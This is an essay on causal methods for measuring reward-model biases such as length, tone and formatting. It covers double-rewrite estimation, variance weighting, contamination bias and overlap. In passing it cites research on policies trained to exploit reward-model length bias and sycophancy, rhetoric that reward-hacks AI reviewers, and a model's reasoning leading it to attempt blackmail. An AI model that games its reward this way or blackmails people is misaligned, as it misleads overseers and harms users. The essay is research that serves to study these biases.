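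Re(y, w) is the rewritten version of response y with the attribute set to w. The obvious estimate compares the reward R for each original with the reward for its rewrite. For a response that has the attribute, the estimated effect is R(y) − R(Re(y, 0)). For one that lacks it, the estimated effect is R(Re(y, 1)) − R(y).

GPT-4o nearly always corrects typos, whatever the instruction was. Suppose such a rewriter works on the 1,000 responses under the original scoring rule (1 point for formal tone, 2 for clean spelling). Every rewritten response comes out with clean spelling:

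| Responses | Number | Original score | After one rewrite | After two rewrites | Effect from one rewrite | Effect from two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal, clean | 400 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Informal, clean | 100 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Formal, misspelled | 100 | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 1 |
| Informal, misspelled | 400 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The single-rewrite estimates average 1.6, which is closer to the truth than the raw difference of 2.2 but still 60% too high. The spelling correction raises the estimated effect of formality when the original was informal and lowers it when the original was formal. If the two groups were the same size and had equally bad spelling, these errors would cancel in the ATE. Here most of the misspelled responses are informal, so the correlation that confounded the raw comparison also biases the single-rewrite estimate.

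RATE therefore never uses the score of an original. It rewrites the rewrite back to the original attribute value and compares the two rewritten versions:

- for a response that has the attribute, δ = R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0));
- for a response that lacks it, δ = R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).

The average of δ over the treated responses estimates the ATT, the average over the untreated responses estimates the ATU, and the average over all responses estimates the ATE. In the table, both rewritten versions have clean spelling, so δ is 1 in every row.

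### The two assumptions

Reber and colleagues divide the features of a response into the target attribute W, other features Z that rewriting leaves alone (such as topic), and features ξ that rewriting may change (such as grammar). They prove that RATE is unbiased, with an error that shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, under two main assumptions:

1. Each rewrite draws new values of ξ from a distribution that does not depend on the direction of the rewrite.
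2. The reward is a sum, R = A(W, Z) + B(ξ), where both parts may also depend on the prompt.

The proof takes a few lines. Let ξ′ be the changeable features after the first rewrite and ξ″ those after the second. For a response that has the attribute,

E[δ] = A(1, Z) + E[B(ξ″)] − A(0, Z) − E[B(ξ′)].

Under the first assumption, the two expectations of B are equal and cancel, which leaves A(1, Z) − A(0, Z). Under the second, this difference is also the effect of the attribute in the original response, whatever its grammar was. Reber and colleagues stress that these conditions are only sufficient, and that the theorem is meant to show that imperfect rewrites can give a correct answer.

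RATE's additivity assumption resembles the constant-effect assumption in the partially linear model, but it is weaker. The effect may vary with the prompt and with Z, as long as it is the same at every value of the features that the rewriter changes. The assumption fails in the earlier example, where formal tone adds 2 points to clean responses and nothing to misspelled ones. After the rewriter has corrected all the spelling, δ is 2 for every response, although the ATE in the original responses is 1.

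The first assumption rules out a rewriter that fixes typos in one direction only, and also one whose polish accumulates. Suppose each rewrite adds polish worth c points, so that a response rewritten twice gains c more than one rewritten once. The ATT is then too high by c and the ATU too low by c, and the errors cancel in the ATE only if the treated and untreated groups are the same size.

### Tests with a known answer

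To check the method, Reber and colleagues needed an attribute whose true effect they could be confident about. They chose whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not matter to a reward model. They then added typos to the reviews that started with a vowel, varying the share of misspelled words, and scored all the reviews with a public reward model, FsfairX-LLaMA3-RM-v0.1.

One review that started with a vowel and had typos in 30% of its words scored −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite starting with a consonant scored −5.6, and so did a second rewrite that started with a vowel again. The single-rewrite comparison therefore attributes a 2-point loss to the vowel, while RATE, which compares the two rewrites, gives an effect of zero. Across the data, as typos became more frequent, the raw comparison and the single-rewrite estimate both moved further below zero, while the RATE estimate stayed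 close to zero.

The second test used a sentiment classifier in place of a reward model, because a review's length should barely affect the classifier's score. Reber and colleagues built a series of data sets in which the share of long reviews rose from 50% to 100% among positive reviews and fell from 50% to zero among negative ones. They report 9,374 reviews per data set, but the counts in their appendix, which exclude texts of more than 512 tokens, add up to 9,148. The estimate from the raw comparison grew with the artificial correlation. Both rewriting estimates stayed near zero, although the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly negative as the correlation grew.

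A third test, on 5,148 responses from the HelpSteer dataset, estimated the effect of helpfulness on the scores of another reward model, ArmoRM. The true effect was unknown, but it should not depend on the correlation between helpfulness and complexity in the sample. As this correlation increased, RATE's estimate stayed nearly constant, while the raw difference in scores grew.

These are good tests of whether RATE removes a correlation in the evaluation data, but they test its assumptions less strictly. A rewriter that corrects every typo satisfies the first assumption automatically, and a vowel at the start of a review is unlikely to interact with spelling. An analyst can run the same kind of check on any attribute by resampling the responses to strengthen a correlation and seeing whether the estimate changes, but the check covers only the features the analyst thinks to vary.

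### Length bias in real reward models

Reber and colleagues then applied RATE to leading public reward models. The raw comparison gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. They suggest the length bias of reward models may be mainly an artefact of raw comparisons. One of the models was built to correct biases in FsfairX, including length bias. The RATE estimates show a smaller improvement on length than the raw comparison does, and they suggest that the model may have started to penalise complexity.

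In one of the paper's examples, an answer about why people shake their limbs after stretching, a longer rewrite scores higher than the original, evidently because of GPT-4o's cleaner prose rather than the added length. The original has about 70 words and scores 0.113, while GPT-4o's longer version has about 117 words and scores 0.127. When GPT-4o shortened that version to about 56 words, the score rose again, to 0.138. The paper also prints the scores of eight more answers, chosen at random from the same dataset. Over these eight, the single-rewrite estimates average 0.019 and the double-rewrite estimates average 0.002. Eight answers are too few for a reliable estimate, but these averages agree with the larger result.

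The shrinkage may have another cause. The raw comparison is between naturally long and naturally short answers, whereas RATE compares the answers GPT-4o produces when told to make a response longer or shorter. If GPT-4o changes length by less than the natural gap, RATE's estimate will be smaller even if each extra word changes the reward by the same amount. Dividing each estimate by its own difference in word count would separate the two explanations.

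*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used the double-rewrite protocol and still found length bias. It tested four reward models and three language models acting as judges, with 100 prompts for each of five attributes. The longer version won in 60.1% of cases, and the version with more list formatting won in 89.5%. These figures count how often a version won, not by how much, so a small but consistent effect could produce them.

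Bharadwaj and colleagues also asked people to compare the pairs. Across all five attributes, the reward models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. They disagreed more than half the time on vague wording and jargon, but only about 15% of the time on list formatting. So although list formatting strongly affects the scores, it mostly does so in the direction people prefer.

### Rewriting under test in 2026

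Recent criticism comes from studies of language models in roles other than reward modelling. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and the model changed its answer in 14.9% of cases. Paraphrasing one sentence without changing the gender led to a different answer in 14.1%. They argue that every edit is a compound treatment, which combines the attribute with one way of expressing it. When they reanalysed an earlier study of medical prompts against a paraphrase baseline, only 5 of 120 tests were significant. The same method did detect gender bias in classifying people's occupations from their biographies, so the baseline does not erase every effect.

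This criticism applies most directly to single rewrites and to measures that count changes in either direction. RATE compares two rewritten texts and keeps the sign of the difference, so random sensitivity to wording averages out. But the treatment is still ambiguous. GPT-4o produces different rewrites, and hence different effects, when told to make a response more helpful than when told to do so by adding relevant information.

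In *How Can Rhetoric Reward-Hack AI Reviewers?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) had two language models rewrite each of 120 conference submissions in opposite directions along six rhetorical dimensions. Five AI reviewers then scored the results. Making a paper's contributions more prominent raised its overall score by 0.19 points on average, but making them less prominent also raised it, by 0.05. An analyst with only the second set of rewrites would have concluded that prominence lowers scores. Comparing the opposite rewrites with each other gives an effect of 0.14 points in favour of prominence. This design also keeps polish from accumulating, because each version is only one rewrite away from the original.

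The results depended heavily on the choice of rewriter. Under the standard review instructions, the difference in score between stronger and weaker emphasis on the evidence was 0.30 points when GPT-5.5 did the rewriting and 0.63 when Opus 4.8 did. RATE's published experiments all use GPT-4o to rewrite responses, and its confidence intervals account for the sampling of responses but not the choice of rewriter.

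A rewriter's style can also interact with the model under study. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), a judge model paraphrased a competitor's answer to hide who wrote it, but the judge's harmful preference for its own answers increased. In RATE, both versions carry the rewriter's style, so a bonus for that style would cancel unless it depended on the attribute.

### Training reward models on edited pairs

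Developers also add edited or artificial pairs to a reward model's training data to teach it which differences should count. Published results showing that this makes reward models less biased are only weak evidence that the edited attribute had been driving the old scores.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *RRM* that if an artefact such as length is perfectly correlated with quality, ordinary training cannot show whether the artefact influenced the annotators. They leave the responses unchanged and add pairs in which a response to the right prompt beats a response to some other prompt, and pairs in which two responses to other prompts tie. Accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 80.61% to 84.15%. But the extra pairs rebalance every artefact at once and also train the model to reward relevance, so the gain does not isolate the effect of any one artefact.

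*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2026) presents CROME, a method that trains reward models on rewritten responses. A language model lists the qualities that matter for a prompt, such as accuracy, and then improves or degrades a response in one of them. The reward model is trained to score the better version higher, and to score pairs of responses equally when they appear under an irrelevant prompt. On RewardBench, CROME reached 87.84%, compared with 82.54% for RRM trained on the same preference data.

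The researchers also looked at 761 test pairs in which the correct response was at least 100 tokens shorter than the wrong one. CROME chose correctly in 83.2% of them, and the ordinary reward model in 63.5%. They take this as evidence that CROME prioritizes content over verbosity. Which edits were responsible is less clear, because some of the rewrites explicitly improve conciseness, and Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that unintended features may change along with the intended one. A language model trained with CROME's preferences still wrote answers almost as long as one trained with the ordinary reward model's, averaging 3,445 against 3,572 on the AlpacaEval benchmark's length measure.

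Kim, Oh and Lee (2026) come closest to attribution in *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, because they diagnose individual preferences before retraining. They sampled pairs in which the preferred response was longer, and had GPT-4o-mini write versions with the same content but a different length. They classed a preference as length-biased if more than half of that pair's versions reversed the reward model's choice. By this rule, 23,651 of 49,861 pairs (47.43%) were biased.

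The sample contained only pairs where the longer response had won, so this figure does not describe preference data in general. The comparison is also between a rewritten response and an unedited one, so it includes any effect of GPT-4o-mini's style, as a single-rewrite estimate does. A filter removed rewrites that changed the meaning, but it did not remove this effect.

Kim and colleagues then retrained the reward model on edited pairs. Its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3% on pairs where people had preferred a much shorter response, and its average accuracy on RewardBench rose from 48.6% to 50.6%. Guessing would give about 50% on both tests, so the retrained model had lost its preference for length without showing much ability to judge content. It was still more useful for training a policy. The policy's average answer length fell from 2,048 to 1,118, and its length-controlled win rate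 rose from 19% to 37%.

In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, retraining on pairs built with the double-rewrite protocol moderately reduced disagreement with people, from 39.4% to 32.5%. Crediting such a change to one attribute is risky because reward-model biases can be linked. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study in which training a policy to exploit either length bias or sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user) also increased the other.

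All of these tests need a candidate attribute first. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, use a language model to propose and refine candidates. They found that Skywork-V2-8B, a leading open reward model, often favours responses with redundant spacing or made-up content. *RewardExplainer* (2026) generates candidates from 50 scored pairs, filters them with counterfactual tests and builds training data from those that pass. To build this data, GPT-4o adds the bias to the rejected response, while the preferred response stays unchanged. Only the rejected responses therefore contain traces of GPT-4o's editing, and a reward model could learn to penalise those traces as well as the bias.

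### What an adjuster could still object

RATE measures effects in text that GPT-4o has rewritten, but developers usually want to know about effects in the responses a policy writes. When Reber and colleagues rewrote a set of responses twice, the distribution of ArmoRM's scores shifted noticeably, even though the second rewrite restored the original sentiment. RATE relies on an additivity assumption to apply the effects it measures to natural text, and the scores of rewritten text alone cannot confirm that assumption. Adjustment doesn't need the assumption because it uses natural responses throughout.

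Unnatural edits can distort the size of an effect. *Thought Branches* (2025) studied sentences in the reasoning that a language model writes before it acts. Sentences written by hand or copied from elsewhere had almost no effect on whether the model attempted blackmail. Replacements sampled from the model had much larger effects, and in some cases eliminated the behaviour. This result may not carry over to reward models, which score a finished response and have no later steps in which to ignore an odd sentence. Kim and colleagues accept that their edits produce responses unlike natural ones, since length and content tend to change together in natural text.

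Some attributes may be impossible to change alone. To illustrate a change in length, Bharadwaj and colleagues expand a short sentence on the benefits of exercise to include aerobic activities, a daily duration of 30 minutes and cortisol levels. A reward model that preferred the longer version could be responding to the added information or to the jargon. According to *Reward Bias Substitution*, scores rise with length when the extra words carry information, which accounts for some of the correlation between reward and length.

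Helpfulness causes a different problem, because removing it can destroy information that the second rewrite cannot restore. One HelpSteer response about treatments for anxiety scored 0.164. GPT-4o's unhelpful version said only that there are pills and talking, and scored 0.047. When told to make this version helpful again, GPT-4o asked the user for more details, and the score fell to 0.040. RATE would record a slightly negative effect of helpfulness for this response. Three of the seven initially helpful responses printed in the paper scored lower after the second rewrite than after the first.

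Reber and colleagues limit RATE to attributes for which a rewrite can approximate the counterfactual, and they admit that judging this is subjective. They found that neutral questions have no sentiment to reverse, and that GPT-4o rewrote one to ask about clothes folded so that they are "annoyingly the same size". Adjustment has trouble with the same attributes, because Imai and Nakamura's method also requires that the attribute can change while the confounding features stay fixed. However, a reader can easily spot a bad rewrite but can't tell by looking at an embedding that it has lost a confounder.

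## What the estimate means when the partially linear model is false

Rewriting gives a separate effect for each response, so the analyst can decide afterwards which responses to average over. Partialling out gives only a single number. If the attribute has the same effect everywhere, as the partially linear model assumes, that number is the effect for every response. If the effect varies, the residual regression still returns a weighted average of the effects, but the data, not the analyst, determine the weights.

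To keep this problem separate from the learners' errors, suppose that the analyst knows the nuisance functions exactly and that unconfoundedness holds.

### Weighting by the variance of the treatment

Let the effect of a binary treatment depend on the confounders, and call it τ(X):

Y = g(X) + τ(X)D + U, with E[U | D, X] = 0.

Since D takes only two values, this equation can describe any pattern of average outcomes. The mean of Y given X is g(X) + τ(X)m(X), where m(X) is the propensity. Subtracting it leaves

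Y − E[Y | X] = τ(X)V + U, where V = D − m(X).

Regressing this on V gives

θ\* = E[τ(X)V²] / E[V²] = E[τ(X)·m(X)(1 − m(X))] / E[m(X)(1 − m(X))],

because a variable that equals 1 with probability m has variance m(1 − m). Each group's effect is weighted by the variance of the treatment in that group. The weight peaks at a propensity of 0.5 and falls to zero as the propensity approaches 0 or 1. Goldsmith-Pinkham, Hull and Kolesár (2024), in *Contamination Bias in Linear Regressions*, credit the result to a 1998 paper by Joshua Angrist on the labour-market effects of voluntary military service.

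Take a made-up reward model and an archive of scored responses, half of them to prompts about work and half to casual prompts. Formal tone adds 1 point on work prompts, where half of the responses are formal, and 5 points on casual prompts, where a tenth are. The ATE is (1 + 5)/2 = 3. The treatment variances are 0.25 and 0.09, so partialling out converges to

(0.25 × 1 + 0.09 × 5) / (0.25 + 0.09) = 0.70/0.34 ≈ 2.06.

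Work prompts get 74% of the weight although they make up half of the archive. More data would not correct this weighting. With 10,000 responses and noise of variance 1, the 95% interval would run from about 1.98 to 2.14. Intervals constructed this way would contain 2.06 about 95% of the time but would almost never contain 3.

The gap between θ\* and the ATE equals the covariance between τ(X) and the treatment variance m(X)(1 − m(X)), divided by the mean of m(X)(1 − m(X)). If the two effects were swapped, the estimate would be 3.94. The gap is zero when the treatment variance is the same for all X, even if the effects vary. In the earlier case where formal tone adds 2 points to clean responses and nothing to misspelled ones, the propensities of 0.8 and 0.2 both give a variance of 0.16, so partialling out returns the ATE of 1.

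For a continuous treatment such as length, Ahrens and colleagues note that θ\* is a positively weighted average of slopes. If each extra word raises a reward model's score up to 200 words and has no effect after that, the estimate depends on how many responses are shorter than 200 words.

### The case for accepting the weighted average

Vansteelandt and Dukes (2020), in *Assumption-lean inference for generalised linear model parameters*, defend this estimand as a deliberate choice. They argue that analysts usually use a model like the partially linear one because they want a short summary, and that few believe it literally. The analyst should therefore choose a quantity that equals θ when the model is true and still summarises the effect when it is false, and estimate it without relying on the model. The variance-weighted average is such a quantity.

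The estimate also describes a kind of population, which Vansteelandt and Dukes compare to that of a randomised trial that recruits people in proportion to m(1 − m). Someone with a 10% chance of treatment would be roughly ten times as likely to join as someone with a 1% chance, while people with chances between 25% and 75% would be almost equally likely to join. Real trials do something similar when they exclude patients whom doctors would always or never treat.

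None of the weights is negative, so an effect that is positive in every group can't produce a negative estimate. Ordinary linear regression lacks this guarantee when the propensity is not linear in the confounders. In an example from an earlier draft of a paper by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, a single confounder is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the propensity is twice the confounder until it levels off at 0.9. Linear regression then gives negative weights to every unit whose confounder exceeds about 0.86. If only those units benefited, the regression would estimate a harm. Flexible learners prevent this by fitting the nonlinear propensity.

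Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues point out that the weighted average is also the effect, per additional treated unit, of a policy that raises everyone's log odds of treatment by the same small amount. Suppose a developer raises a language model's log odds of responding formally by the same small amount on every prompt. In the made-up archive, 74% of the additional formal responses would be to work prompts, and the average gain per additional formal response would be 2.06 points, which is the figure this developer needs, rather than 3.

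Accepting the weighted average restricts the choice of estimator. In the version of DML that subtracts g(X) from the outcome, a good outcome model can make up for a poor treatment model, as described earlier, but only if the effect is constant. When the effect varies, Y − g(X) − θ\*D no longer has mean zero at each value of X, so errors in the propensity affect the estimate in direct proportion.

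Suppose a learner predicts propensities of 0.45 and 0.15 for the two kinds of prompt instead of 0.5 and 0.1, while the outcome functions are exact. Halving the errors gives the second row:

| Error in the propensity | Subtracting g(X) | Subtracting E[Y \| X] |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.94 | 2.03 |
| 0.025 | 2.00 | 2.05 |
| None | 2.06 | 2.06 |

Subtracting E[Y | X] keeps the estimating equation orthogonal whether or not the model is true. Vansteelandt and Dukes tested the estimator that subtracts g(X) instead, in a simulation with 50 observations and a varying effect. Its usual 95% intervals contained the weighted average in 87.3% of samples, compared with 94.9% for intervals that did not rely on the model.

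### The case against it, and the price of the ATE

The weights describe a population that the analyst did not choose and may not be able to identify. *A Unified Framework for Causal Estimand Selection* (2024) makes this criticism of overlap weights, the name for m(1 − m) in medical statistics. The weights are easy to list when there are two kinds of prompt, but when the text representation has several thousand numbers, the analyst can say only that the estimate mostly concerns responses whose tone was hard to predict.

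The weights also depend on where the responses come from. Suppose a developer measures the effect of formal tone, trains a policy, and repeats the measurement on the new policy's responses with the same reward model. The new policy answers half of the casual prompts formally, so both treatment variances are now 0.25, and the estimate rises from 2.06 to 3. The developer might wrongly conclude that the reward model now gives formality a larger reward. The ATE is 3 in both archives, provided the mix of prompts stays the same.

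The AIPW score avoids the problem because it estimates outcomes separately with and without the treatment, then averages the difference over all units equally. The cost of doing so depends on overlap. This table assumes 10,000 responses, noise of variance 1 and correct nuisance functions, and makes formal responses to casual prompts progressively rarer:

| Formal share, casual prompts | Partialling out converges to | Standard error | AIPW converges to | Standard error |
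|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.06 | 0.041 | 3 | 0.034 |
| 1% | 1.15 | 0.035 | 3 | 0.075 |
| 0.1% | 1.02 | 0.029 | 3 | 0.225 |

In the last row, the AIPW estimate for casual prompts relies on about five formal responses, too few to trust the normal approximation. Partialling out remains precise because it gives those prompts almost no weight. The general pattern follows from an efficiency bound in the earlier draft by Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues, which takes the confounders as fixed, the propensities as known and the noise variance as constant. The lowest possible variance for the ATE is then proportional to the average of 1/(m(1 − m)), which a few extreme propensities can make very large. For the variance-weighted effect, the lowest possible variance is proportional to 1 divided by the average of m(1 − m), which those propensities hardly affect.

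Partialling out can be the less precise of the two, as the first row shows. When the effect varies, its variation around θ\* adds noise to the residual regression.

Both estimates use the same kinds of prediction models, so reporting both takes little extra work. Close agreement between them suggests that the weighting hardly matters. If the AIPW interval is very wide and the variance-weighted interval is narrow, the archive contains information about the attribute's effect on some responses but not all. The variance-weighted estimate is good evidence of whether an attribute raises or lowers scores where its presence varies, but it is a poor basis for comparing effect sizes between archives.

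### When several attributes share one regression

Audits of reward models usually examine more than one attribute. A natural way to study length, tone and formatting together is to subtract what the prompt predicts from each attribute and from the score, then regress the score's residual on the three attribute residuals. But if the effects vary, the coefficient on one attribute can include part of another's effect. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues call this contamination bias and show that it can arise no matter how flexibly the analyst models the confounders.

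Their illustration has two schools of equal size, which randomly assign pupils to a small class, a class with a teaching aide or an ordinary class. One school puts 5% of its pupils in small classes and 45% in classes with an aide. The other puts 45% in small classes and 45% in classes with an aide. Small classes have no effect on any pupil's score, and the aide raises scores by 1 only at the second school. A regression of scores on both treatments and a school indicator estimates the effect of small classes as −0.47.

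The treatments do not have to exclude each other for this to happen. Suppose a reward model gives 2 points for a bulleted list on technical prompts, nothing for one on conversational prompts, and nothing for length on either. The two kinds of prompt are equally common, and the responses divide as follows:

| | Technical prompts | Conversational prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Long, with a list | 40% | 25% |
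| Long, without | 10% | 25% |
| Short, with a list | 10% | 25% |
| Short, without | 40% | 25% |

Regressing the score on length and lists, after subtracting the averages for each kind of prompt, gives a coefficient of 0.90 on lists and 0.33 on length. The regression separates the two attributes using a single average relationship, in which a list makes a response 30 percentage points more likely to be long. On technical prompts the difference is 60 points, so the regression removes only part of the link between length and lists there. Because lists earn points only on technical prompts, the regression attributes part of their effect to length. If lists earned their 2 points on conversational prompts instead, the coefficient on length would be −0.33.

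Contamination is zero if the other attributes have constant effects, or if the attributes are independent of one another within each kind of prompt. In general, the contamination from another attribute equals the covariance between that attribute's effect and a set of weights that average to zero. The analyst can estimate those weights from the treatments and confounders alone, and use them to check how much contamination there could be.

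In practice the bias is sometimes negligible. The earlier draft analyses test scores for 5,868 kindergarten pupils in Project STAR, an experiment with small classes and teaching aides. The estimated effect of a small class was 5.36 percentile points, of which 0.16 was contamination. The effects varied widely between schools, but the variation was nearly unrelated to the weights. The worst possible matching of effects to weights would have produced a bias of about 1.7 points.

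The published paper finds no evidence of contamination in six experiments, but economically and statistically meaningful bias in two of three observational studies. Experiments tend to assign treatments in similar proportions everywhere, which keeps the weights small. Archives of model responses are observational, and the use of lists, long answers and formal language varies greatly between kinds of prompt. Regressions that include many style features at once, such as the one Fradkin and colleagues fitted to Arena votes, are therefore also at risk, although nobody seems to have measured the contamination in them.

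The usual remedy is to estimate one effect at a time and treat the other attributes as confounders. A flexible learner then predicts length from the kind of prompt, the presence of a list, and their interaction. In the example, this reduces the coefficient on length to zero. But each attribute now has its own variance weights, so the estimates for length and tone may describe different populations. An analyst who wants to rank the attributes must compare them on a common population, either by estimating an ATE for each or by using the same weights for all of them.

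### Preference votes and the logistic link

So far the outcome has been a reward model's score. If it is instead a vote between two responses, from a person or a language-model judge, residual regression has a further problem. Let Y be 1 if the first response wins and A be the difference in the attribute between the two responses. The Bradley-Terry model then has the form

P(Y = 1 | A, X) = σ(βA + r(X)),

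where r(X) is the contribution of everything else about the pair. This is called a logistic partially linear model.

In the ordinary partially linear model, subtracting the outcome's average given X removes g(X). Here r(X) is inside the nonlinear function σ, and averaging σ's output is not the same as applying σ to the average input, so subtraction doesn't remove r(X). Converting each vote to log odds first doesn't work either, because the log odds of a single 0 or 1 are infinite.

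Suppose β = 1. If the responses are otherwise evenly matched, formal tone raises the first one's chance of winning from 50% to 73%. If r(X) = 3, the chance rises from 95% to 98%. If the two kinds of pair are equally common and tone is assigned at random in equal proportions, residual regression returns the average gain of about 13 percentage points. This is a legitimate summary of win rates, but it is not β. Converting the average win rates to log odds gives an effect of 0.81, not 1.

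Liu (2020), in *A Note on Debiased/Double Machine Learning Logistic Partially Linear Model*, builds on an estimating equation by Tan. In its simplest form, β is the value at which the average of

(Y·e^(−βA) − (1 − Y)·e^(r(X))) × (A − m₀(X))

is zero. Under the model, the odds of winning are e^(βA + r(X)), so the first bracket averages zero for every combination of A and X. The second bracket is a treatment residual, but m₀(X) is the expected value of A among pairs with Y = 0, not among all pairs. An error in r(X) only enters through pairs with Y = 0, where this residual averages zero. The equation is therefore Neyman orthogonal, and it identifies β if either nuisance function is correct.

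Learning r(X) is harder than learning an ordinary prediction because standard algorithms return a probability, while r(X) is the part of its log odds that remains after subtracting βA. *Double/Debiased Machine Learning for Logistic Partially Linear Model* (Liu, Zhang and Zhou, 2020) solves this with full model refitting, a procedure that works with any standard learner. The resulting estimate is asymptotically normal if the root mean squared errors of both nuisance estimates shrink faster than n^(−1/4), the same rule of thumb as for ordinary DML. The paper applies the method to a Chilean policy reform on emergency contraception. Using it on preference pairs would be a new application.

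This equation still assumes a constant β. Vansteelandt and Dukes drop that assumption and target the variance-weighted average of the effects on the log odds. Their recipe has four steps:

1. Predict the treatment from X, and the probability p of Y = 1 from A and X together.
2. Convert p to log odds, and estimate the average of these log odds given X.
3. For each observation, compute (Y − p)/(p(1 − p)), plus the log odds, minus their average given X.
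4. Regress the result on the treatment residual without an intercept. With cross-fitting, the ordinary robust standard error is valid if the predictions are accurate enough.

When p = 0.98, the division in the third step multiplies the prediction error by 51, so a few surprising votes on one-sided pairs can dominate the estimate.

An analyst who only wants to explain a reward model's scores can avoid all this. The scores are ordinary numbers, so plain partialling out works on them. Because Bradley-Terry training puts them on the log-odds scale, the result is already an effect on the log odds that the reward model implies.

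### Interactions that an additive account hides

The effect of one attribute may depend on another. Suppose a reward model scores responses to a certain prompt as follows, and all four kinds are equally common:

| | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 2 | 1 |
| Long | 2 | 3 |

Partialling out gives length an effect of 1 and lists an effect of 0. Both averages are correct, but a report that treated them as additive effects would mislead a developer. Using a list lowers the score of a short response by 1 point and raises the score of a long one by 1, while length adds nothing in prose and 2 points in a list. The developer might penalise length and leave lists alone, although the reward model scores long lists highest. In an archive where 90% of the responses were long, partialling out would give lists an effect of 0.8 for the same reward model.

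The interaction is the score for having both attributes, plus the score for having neither, minus the two scores for having only one. Here it is 3 + 2 − 2 − 1 = 2. Vansteelandt and Dukes extend their approach to this quantity. When the two attributes are independent given the confounders, the analyst can multiply their residuals and regress the score on the product, which gives 2 here. If the attributes are correlated, the method must also remove everything that either attribute and the confounders can explain without the other attribute.

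Estimating the interaction between two attributes takes much more data than estimating the average effect of one. If the attributes are independent and each appears in half of the responses, the same precision takes four times as many responses. If each appears in a tenth, it takes eleven times as many, because only 1% of the responses have both. The thirteen features that Fradkin and colleagues used form 78 pairs, so an auditor has to choose which pairs to test.

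Few published analyses test any. The citation study mentioned earlier tested only one, and RATE's additivity assumption rules some of them out in advance.

Whether an interaction exists can depend on the scale of the outcome. In the voting example, formal tone added exactly 1 to the log odds in every pair, so it did not interact with anything on that scale. But it raised the win rate by 23 percentage points in close contests and by only 3 in one-sided ones.

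## Whether an attribute still varies once the text is held fixed

The examples so far left plenty of variation in the treatment because they adjusted for one simple feature at a time, such as spelling or the kind of prompt. Real responses differ in many other ways that may affect the score, and adjusting for more of them can leave little or no variation in the attribute.

### When the score is a function of the text

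Let T be the prompt and response together, R = f(T) the reward model's score, and D = a(T) the attribute. An analyst who adjusts for T itself can predict both perfectly:

E[R | T] = R and E[D | T] = D.

If the text fully determines the attribute, every residual is zero, and the residual regression divides zero by zero. In practice, learners make prediction errors, so software will usually still return a number, but it is a ratio of those errors, not an estimate of the effect.

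Once the text is held fixed, the attribute's residual is zero. In a study of human readers, the outcome still varies, because people react differently to the same words. If the outcome is a reward model's deterministic score, its residual is zero as well, because the text determines the score.

The analyst therefore has to adjust for a representation X that leaves something out. The partially linear model then reads

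R = θD + g(X) + U,

where U would normally be noise. Here U consists entirely of text that affects the score and that X omits. The usual assumption E[U | D, X] = 0 becomes a substantive claim about the archive: among responses with the same representation, the omitted text must be worth as much, on average, in formal responses as in informal ones.

Suppose the made-up reward model also gives a point for a worked example, so that R = W + 2Z + S, where S = 1 if the response contains one. The analyst's representation records only spelling. If, among responses with the same spelling, examples are equally common in formal and informal ones, partialling out spelling gives the correct effect of tone, 1. If instead 60% of those formal responses and 40% of the informal ones contain an example, the estimate is 1.2. The reward model and the representation are the same in both cases, and in the second,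 more data would only narrow the confidence interval around 1.2.

*Pragmatic DML with AI-Learned Representations* (2026) makes the general point that replacing the full data with a representation changes both the regressions and the population quantity that DML centres on.

The gap is E[VU]/E[V²], where V is the part of the attribute that X cannot predict. Its size is at most

√(E[U²] / E[V²]).

A richer representation shrinks both the numerator and the denominator of the limit on the bias. If it captures tone before the other attributes that raise the reward, the limit grows. An embedding that records tone well but worked examples poorly could therefore be a worse set of confounders than spelling alone.

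### How much overlap a representation can leave

*The Confounder Trap* relates overlap to how well the representation predicts the attribute. The Bayes error is the lowest error rate any classifier could achieve when making this prediction. It equals the average of min(e, 1 − e), where e is the propensity given the representation. If the representation contains only spelling, the best rule is to guess "formal" for clean responses and "informal" for misspelled ones, which is wrong 20% of the time.

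For any α between 0 and 1/2, the theorem states that

share of documents with α ≤ e ≤ 1 − α is at most (Bayes error)/α.

The Bayes error is an average over documents, and every document with a propensity between α and 1 − α contributes at least α to it, so the error cannot be small if many documents are in that band. For example, if an embedding reveals tone with a Bayes error of 1%, at most 10% of the responses have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9.

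The Bayes error is unobserved, but it is the lowest error rate any classifier can achieve. If a classifier makes very few errors on a large held-out sample, that is therefore strong evidence that overlap is poor, but many errors prove little because a better classifier might exist.

This complicates the advice to choose learners by predictive accuracy. *Econometrics with Pre-Trained Embeddings for Unstructured Data* (2026) compares controls for a treatment outside the text, the payment offered for an online task. With one boosting learner, the best embeddings of the task descriptions explained 41% of the out-of-sample variation in payment, compared with 33% for the hand-built controls. That is an improvement, because controls that predict the payment better probably capture more of what determines it. If the treatment were the formality of the task description, the same gain might mean only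 that the embeddings had encoded the formality.

Overlap can also get worse when the treatment is not part of the text. In *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, Zhang and Cai (2025) simulate a treatment that depends on one hidden variable with good overlap, then give the learner many redundant proxies for that variable. As the number of proxies grows, more of the estimated propensities move towards 0 or 1. They address this by training a network to keep only the words that matter for adjustment.

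On semi-synthetic data built from sepsis patients' clinical notes, two earlier neural methods produced propensities below 0.03 or above 0.97 for 29% and 31% of cases. Selecting words reduced this share to 11%, and its AIPW intervals had 90% coverage, compared with 85% and 87.5% for the earlier methods. But when the confounding was spread over the whole document, selecting words gave more bias than keeping every word. A reward model whose score depends on a response's overall quality may resemble that harder case.

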